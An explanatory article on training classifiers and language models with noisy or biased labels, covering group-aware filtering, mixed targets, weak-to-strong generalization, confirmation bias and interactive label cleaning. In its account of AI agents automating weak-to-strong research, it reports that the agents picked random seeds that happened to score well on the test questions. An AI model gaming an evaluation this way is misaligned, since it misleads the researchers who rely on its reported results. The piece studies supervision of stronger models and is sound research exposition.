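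For the main experiments, the researchers added bias to four real datasets. In the harder setting, they changed 40% of the negative labels in the advantaged group to positive and 40% of the positive labels in the other group to negative. The table compares three methods. Label bias correction keeps all the examples but changes their weights. The gap is the difference between the groups in the share of positive cases that the classifier recognises.

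| Dataset and task | Ordinary confident learning: error / gap | Group-aware filtering: error / gap | Label bias correction: error / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 25.1% / 0.24 | 16.8% / 0.15 | 20.1% / 0.18 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 49.8% / 0.19 | 31.9% / 0.17 | 35.2% / 0.16 |
| Law school (passing the bar exam) | 16.0% / 0.26 | 9.3% / 0.09 | 9.7% / 0.06 |
| Credit (default on a loan) | 20.5% / 0.03 | 19.3% / 0.02 | 20.5% / 0.02 |

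Group-aware filtering had the lowest error on all four datasets and a smaller gap than ordinary confident learning on each. Reweighting had a gap as small or slightly smaller on three of them, so removing examples isn't the only way to reduce this kind of bias, or always the fairest. The main comparison leaves out ordinary training with no filter, so we can't tell from it whether ordinary confident learning made the bias worse or just failed to remove it.

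The experiment was also easier than most real cases. The researchers knew which group the bias harmed, and they counted the datasets' original labels as the truth, although real records of income or reoffending may already be biased. In practice, a developer has to find out independently which group is harmed and which labels are correct. If a network gives little probability to the label "high income" for a woman in the Adult data, it may have trained on too few women with high incomes, but if the unlikely label is "low income", someone may have changed it.

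## What happens when a model is trained to prefer its own answer to the label?

A filter or a very small weight stops a label from influencing the model. Some methods go further and train the model towards its own answer on the same example. This corrects the error without anyone checking it if the label is wrong and the model is right, but it strengthens the model's mistake if the model is wrong.

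### Mixing the label with the model's answer

These methods usually replace the label with a mixed target, which divides the probability between the label and the answer the model currently prefers:

target = (1 − α) × label + α × preferred answer.

The mixing weight α is 0 in ordinary fine-tuning. In case A of the 20-answer example, the label has a probability of 0.05 and its rival has 0.95. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 for each. The gradient on the scores is again the model's probabilities minus the target, so training raises the label's score in proportion to 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and lowers the rival's by the same amount.

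| Target in case A | First push towards the label | Label probability at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.95 | 1 |
| Half label, half preferred answer | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| A quarter label, three quarters preferred answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The first update still pushes the model towards the label in all three rows, but with a mixed target, later updates can push it away. Suppose α is 0.75 and training on similar examples has already raised the label's probability to 0.40. The push is then 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, so this example now moves the model back towards its own answer.

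If the mixing weight α is below one half, training can replace the model's preferred answer with the label. With α = 0.4, for example, the target gives the label 0.6. Once the label's probability passes 0.5, the label becomes the model's preferred answer, so the target puts all its weight on the label and training moves the label's probability toward 1. If α is above one half, training on this example alone never changes which answer the model prefers.

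All this depends on using only the preferred answer. If the target included the model's full list of probabilities *p* instead, the gradient would be

*p* − [(1 − α) × label + α*p*] = (1 − α)(*p* − label),

which is just ordinary fine-tuning with a weight of 1 − α. The label would win in the end, only more slowly.

### Learning from a weaker model

The best-known test of a mixed target comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied how people could train future AI models whose work they can't reliably judge. The experiments used small language models to supervise large ones from the GPT-4 family, as a stand-in for people supervising those future models.

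They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. Then they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

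where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would recover nothing.

The students did better than that even with ordinary fine-tuning. But they also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the errors. The researchers therefore added a confidence term to the loss:

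loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's preferred answer).

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The sum of the two parts equals a single cross-entropy loss against the mixed target. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. While α is small, the student learns mainly from the supervisor. For the largest students, α passes one half after about 13% of training, and from then on the loss favours the student's answer wherever it still disagrees with the supervisor's.

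The tests covered 22 language tasks, each reduced to a choice between two answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the change came from the student copying the supervisor's wrong labels less often. The term also made it less important to stop training at the right moment. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, stopping when accuracy on the correct labels peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap with ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence term.

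Adding the term gave slightly worse results than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it brought little or no benefit when supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. In these cases the student's own answers were probably not much better than its supervisor's, so there was little to gain from keeping them.

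The two-answer tasks also suited the method. The researchers decided which answer the student preferred by setting a threshold that split each batch in half, which kept the student from coming to give the same answer every time. This works because they had balanced the datasets, and they consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers. For chess puzzles, their best method was to train a series of increasingly large models, each on the previous one's labels.

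The hardest task was predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. Extra training on the text of the conversations helped most, adding 10 to 20 points.

Burns and colleagues also tried a simple filter that kept only the 5 to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when about 60% of the supervisor's labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were. The supervisors were well calibrated, so poor calibration doesn't explain this result. Such a strict filter discards many correct labels, and the examples it keeps are likely the easy ones.

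### When the errors follow a pattern

A student can ignore its supervisor's errors only if they are harder to learn than the task itself. Burns and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using two equally accurate sets of labels. When the errors were random flips, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a classifier that used some of the same activations as the student, the student could reproduce the errors and was barely more accurate than its labels.

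A more extreme test added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the student could copy it just by reading. The average share of the gap recovered was 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence term, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The 0.046 average has a margin of 0.108, so it is not clearly above zero, although the confidence term did help on several individual tasks.

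The mixed target suggests that the term failed because the student quickly learns to copy the supervisor's answer from the prompt while α is small. By the time α is large, the student already prefers the supervisor's answer, and the term reinforces it. A confidence term can only preserve disagreements that still exist, so it also can't help when both models share an error from the start.

Burns and colleagues point out that this may matter more in the future than it did in their main experiments. Their large models had never learned to imitate small ones, and the largest were the worst at copying their supervisors' errors. But language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes.

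*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for linear students, which can only add up weighted inputs. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, there are three coin tosses, *u*, *z* and *v*, each worth 1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can use only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*.

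Suppose the correct answer is *u*/2 + *v*. The supervisor's error is then 1.5*u* + *z*, so its mean squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student can represent all of this error but lacks the useful *v*, so its mean squared error is 4.25. If the correct answer is instead −*u*/2 − *v*, the supervisor's mean squared error is 11.25, and the student's is only 8.25 because *v* is now part of the error and the student leaves it out. The student is therefore less accurate than the supervisor in the first case and more accurate in the second. Since the inputs and both sets of answers are identical in the two cases, no method can tell them apart without some correct labels.

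Mixing the model's answers with the labels doesn't remove this difficulty. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that a mixture of two biased sources generally won't converge on the truth, however much data there is. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, the weak labels imply 0.9, and the true rate is 0.5. Every mixture then lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

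Shortcuts like the background in Waterbirds are a common source of patterned errors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors trained on data where the shortcut fails for a minority group. With enough examples, the student always improved on its supervisor if the group was equally common in the supervisor's data and the student's. The gain shrank as the two shares moved apart, and it could vanish. They propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This improved results in their tests, though it relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right.

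Stopping early can also limit the damage. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes simple image networks mathematically and finds that, with abundant data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training but may lose accuracy if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training and finds that the supervisor must be both accurate and well calibrated.

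### Deciding example by example

A fixed α gives the model's answers the same weight on every example, although the model may know one subject and not another. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore uses the strong model's answers only where that model is predicted to know the answer, and the weak labels elsewhere. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses internal activations to estimate which weak labels to trust.

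The earlier formula for disputed labels also shows how much to trust the student and the supervisor. Suppose a well-calibrated student assigns a probability of 0.95 to one of two answers, the supervisor chooses the other, and their errors are independent. The probability that the supervisor's label is right is then 0.17 if the supervisor's accuracy is 80%, 0.50 if it is 95%, and 0.84 if it is 99%. This probability could be used directly as the label's weight in a mixed target.

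*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a method that works in roughly this way. The team had nine AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a model an eighth its size. The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. The method estimates the supervisor's error rate for each example from its confidence, the student's original preference and how stable that preference is across differently worded prompts. It then combines the evidence from the supervisor and the student using the same kind of calculation, and repeats the process with the newly trained student. It recovered 78% of the gap.

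Another method, which recovered 93%, uses a probe to look for an answer in the student's hidden states without any labels. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the example gets a high weight. If they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the method gives the example almost no weight instead of choosing between their answers.

The agents' best method recovered 97%. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods, and the best of those recovered 23%, but the four did not include Burns and colleagues' confidence term. The agents' scores are also probably too high, because the agents could have unlimited predictions scored on the test questions, and the researchers caught them choosing random seeds that happened to score well.

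How well such a method transfers depends on what the student already knows. A method that relied heavily on the student's original answers worked for checking mathematics but failed for checking computer code, where those answers were much less accurate. The researchers also tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise, because the model's original preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that asking for a single-letter answer failed to bring out what the model knew.

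### Mistakes that become training data

Training a model on its own answers can create a feedback loop. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a wrong answer and 0.40 to the right one. If the wrong answer becomes the target, training raises its probability, perhaps to 0.95, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20 nats. When a similar example later appears with a correct label, the model confidently predicts the wrong answer. Entropy weighting would have given that label a weight of 0.22 before this training but now gives it 0.07, and a filter might remove it as an error.

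Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured this effect, known as confirmation bias, in image classifiers. They gave a network correct labels for only a few hundred or a few thousand photographs from CIFAR-10. After training briefly on these, the network predicted labels for the rest, trained on its predictions and updated them after every pass through the data.

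| Training method | Error with 500 correct labels | Error with 4,000 correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| The network's predictions as targets | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| The same, with at least 16 correctly labelled photographs per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| The same, with mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Mixup blends pairs of photographs and their labels, for example 70% of a cat with 30% of a dog, which makes the network less confident. The other measure puts more of the 500 correctly labelled photographs in each batch of 100, which would otherwise contain only about one. Without these measures, the network became far more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on. Each measure reduced that certainty.

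Whether the loop does harm depends on how good the model is when it starts. Networks trained only on the correct labels had error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. These figures come from different test photographs and slightly different training, but the contrast is clear. Learning from its own predictions made the network worse with 500 labels but helped it with 4,000, even without protection. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias is worse with fewer labels, and that more accurate predictions early in training reduce it.

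Rewarding confidence directly can make the problem much worse. Arazo and colleagues' loss has one term that favours low entropy and another that penalises predicting some classes too often. With 500 labels and a weak penalty, increasing the weight of the entropy term from 0.1 to 2 raised the error from 22.9% to 84.0%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. This happened with both mixup and the extra labelled photographs in use. Burns and colleagues guard against the same kind of collapse with a threshold that splits each batch in half.

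The language-model results are consistent with this. The confidence term did worst with the smaller students, and Wen and colleagues' method failed where the student's original answers were poor. But these results are final scores, and Burns and colleagues did not track whether individual wrong answers gained confidence during training, so the direct evidence for the loop comes from experiments on photographs.

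### Asking a person

The loop continues because nothing outside the model checks its answers. Mattia Zeni and colleagues introduced skeptical learning in 2019 for programs that learn from one person's reports, such as a phone assistant that asks where its owner is. If the program is more confident in its own prediction than in the person's answer, it asks the person to reconsider instead of correcting the answer automatically.

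*Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (2020) points out that an overconfident program may keep challenging a person who is usually right, and may never query that person about new situations because its confidence is already high. The paper replaces the original classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows the further a new example is from its training examples.

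*Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) tested this version with students at the University of Trento. For three weeks, an app asked the students every half hour where they were, while the program learned to predict their answers from their phones' sensors. In the second and third weeks, the app also sent them a list of doubtful answers every evening.

The students left more than half of these challenges unanswered on most days. When they did respond, they confirmed their original answer about 60% of the time, accepted the program's prediction 25% of the time, and chose a third location 15% of the time. The program was therefore right to challenge an answer more often (40%) than it was right about the correct location (25%). Challenging the students did not improve later predictions compared with a version that never did so.

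This was a difficult test for the method. The students answered only one simple question and were mostly consistent, so there were few errors to find. Much of the sensor data was also missing, and some students may have rejected the program's suggestions out of annoyance. Still, replacing their answers with the program's predictions would have been wrong three times out of four.

### Showing the example behind the doubt

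Another weakness of skeptical learning is that it challenges only new labels. At first the program has learned too little to challenge any label, so it accepts them all, including wrong ones. Those errors stay in its training data and can later make it challenge correct labels.

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents CINCER, a method that lets the person correct the old errors too. CINCER measures doubt by the margin, which is the probability the model gives its preferred answer minus the probability it gives the label. The margin is 0.90 in case A and zero in case B, and the researchers treated a margin of 0.2 or more as suspicious. CINCER then looks for a counter-example, an older training example that supports the model's prediction, and has the person check both labels.

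The ideal counter-example is the one whose removal would most increase the probability of the new label. Finding it directly would mean retraining the model once for every older example, so CINCER estimates the effect from gradients. If *g* is the gradient of the loss on an example, each older example *k* gets the score

−*g*(new)ᵀ *F*⁻¹ *g*(*k*),

and the highest score wins. *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which adjusts for how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Leave it out for a moment and take a model with two weights. If the new example's gradient is (2, −1), an older example with the gradient (−1.5, 1) scores 4, while one with (1, 0) scores −2. The first gradient points almost the opposite way from the new one, so learning that older example made the new label less probable. CINCER considers only older examples whose label matches the model's prediction, since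 the person could otherwise find it hard to see the connection.

Suppose a new image of a handwritten digit is labelled "7", the model confidently predicts "1", and the counter-example is an older image labelled "1". The person's verdicts then distinguish between cases in which the model may be equally confident.

| New label, "7" | Older label, "1" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The new label is an error, and the model's doubt was justified |
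| Right | Wrong | The model learned from an earlier error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both labels need correcting |
| Right | Right | The new example is an exception, or the model has learned a poor rule |

The model may give "1" a probability of 0.95 in both of the first two rows, so confidence alone can't distinguish them. The person supplies the missing evidence from outside the model. The answer also shows what to correct, so in the second row the person can keep the correct label and fix the cause of the false belief.

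In tests on five datasets with 20% of the labels changed at random, CINCER corrected 33 to 80% more labels than versions that corrected only new examples. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and only about 5% of its questions involved two correct labels. Part of this advantage comes from asking about two labels at a time, which is more work for the person. But relabelling the faulty counter-examples produced better models than deleting them, so the corrections themselves were useful.

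Random errors are the easiest kind for CINCER, because a wrong older label is usually isolated. In RVL-CDIP, hundreds of similar pages can have the same wrong label. Correcting one would hardly change the model's prediction, although a person who saw it might recognise the pattern. For such cases, Teso and colleagues suggest finding and correcting whole groups of examples, but they did not test this.

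When a fine-tuned language model doubts a label, the belief behind that doubt may come from pretraining, in which case no example in the fine-tuning data explains it. CINCER would still choose the highest-scoring example, even if it had little to do with the belief. To find the source, a developer would have to search the pretraining text, as Xue and colleagues did for OLMo2, and a single belief may come from thousands of passages.
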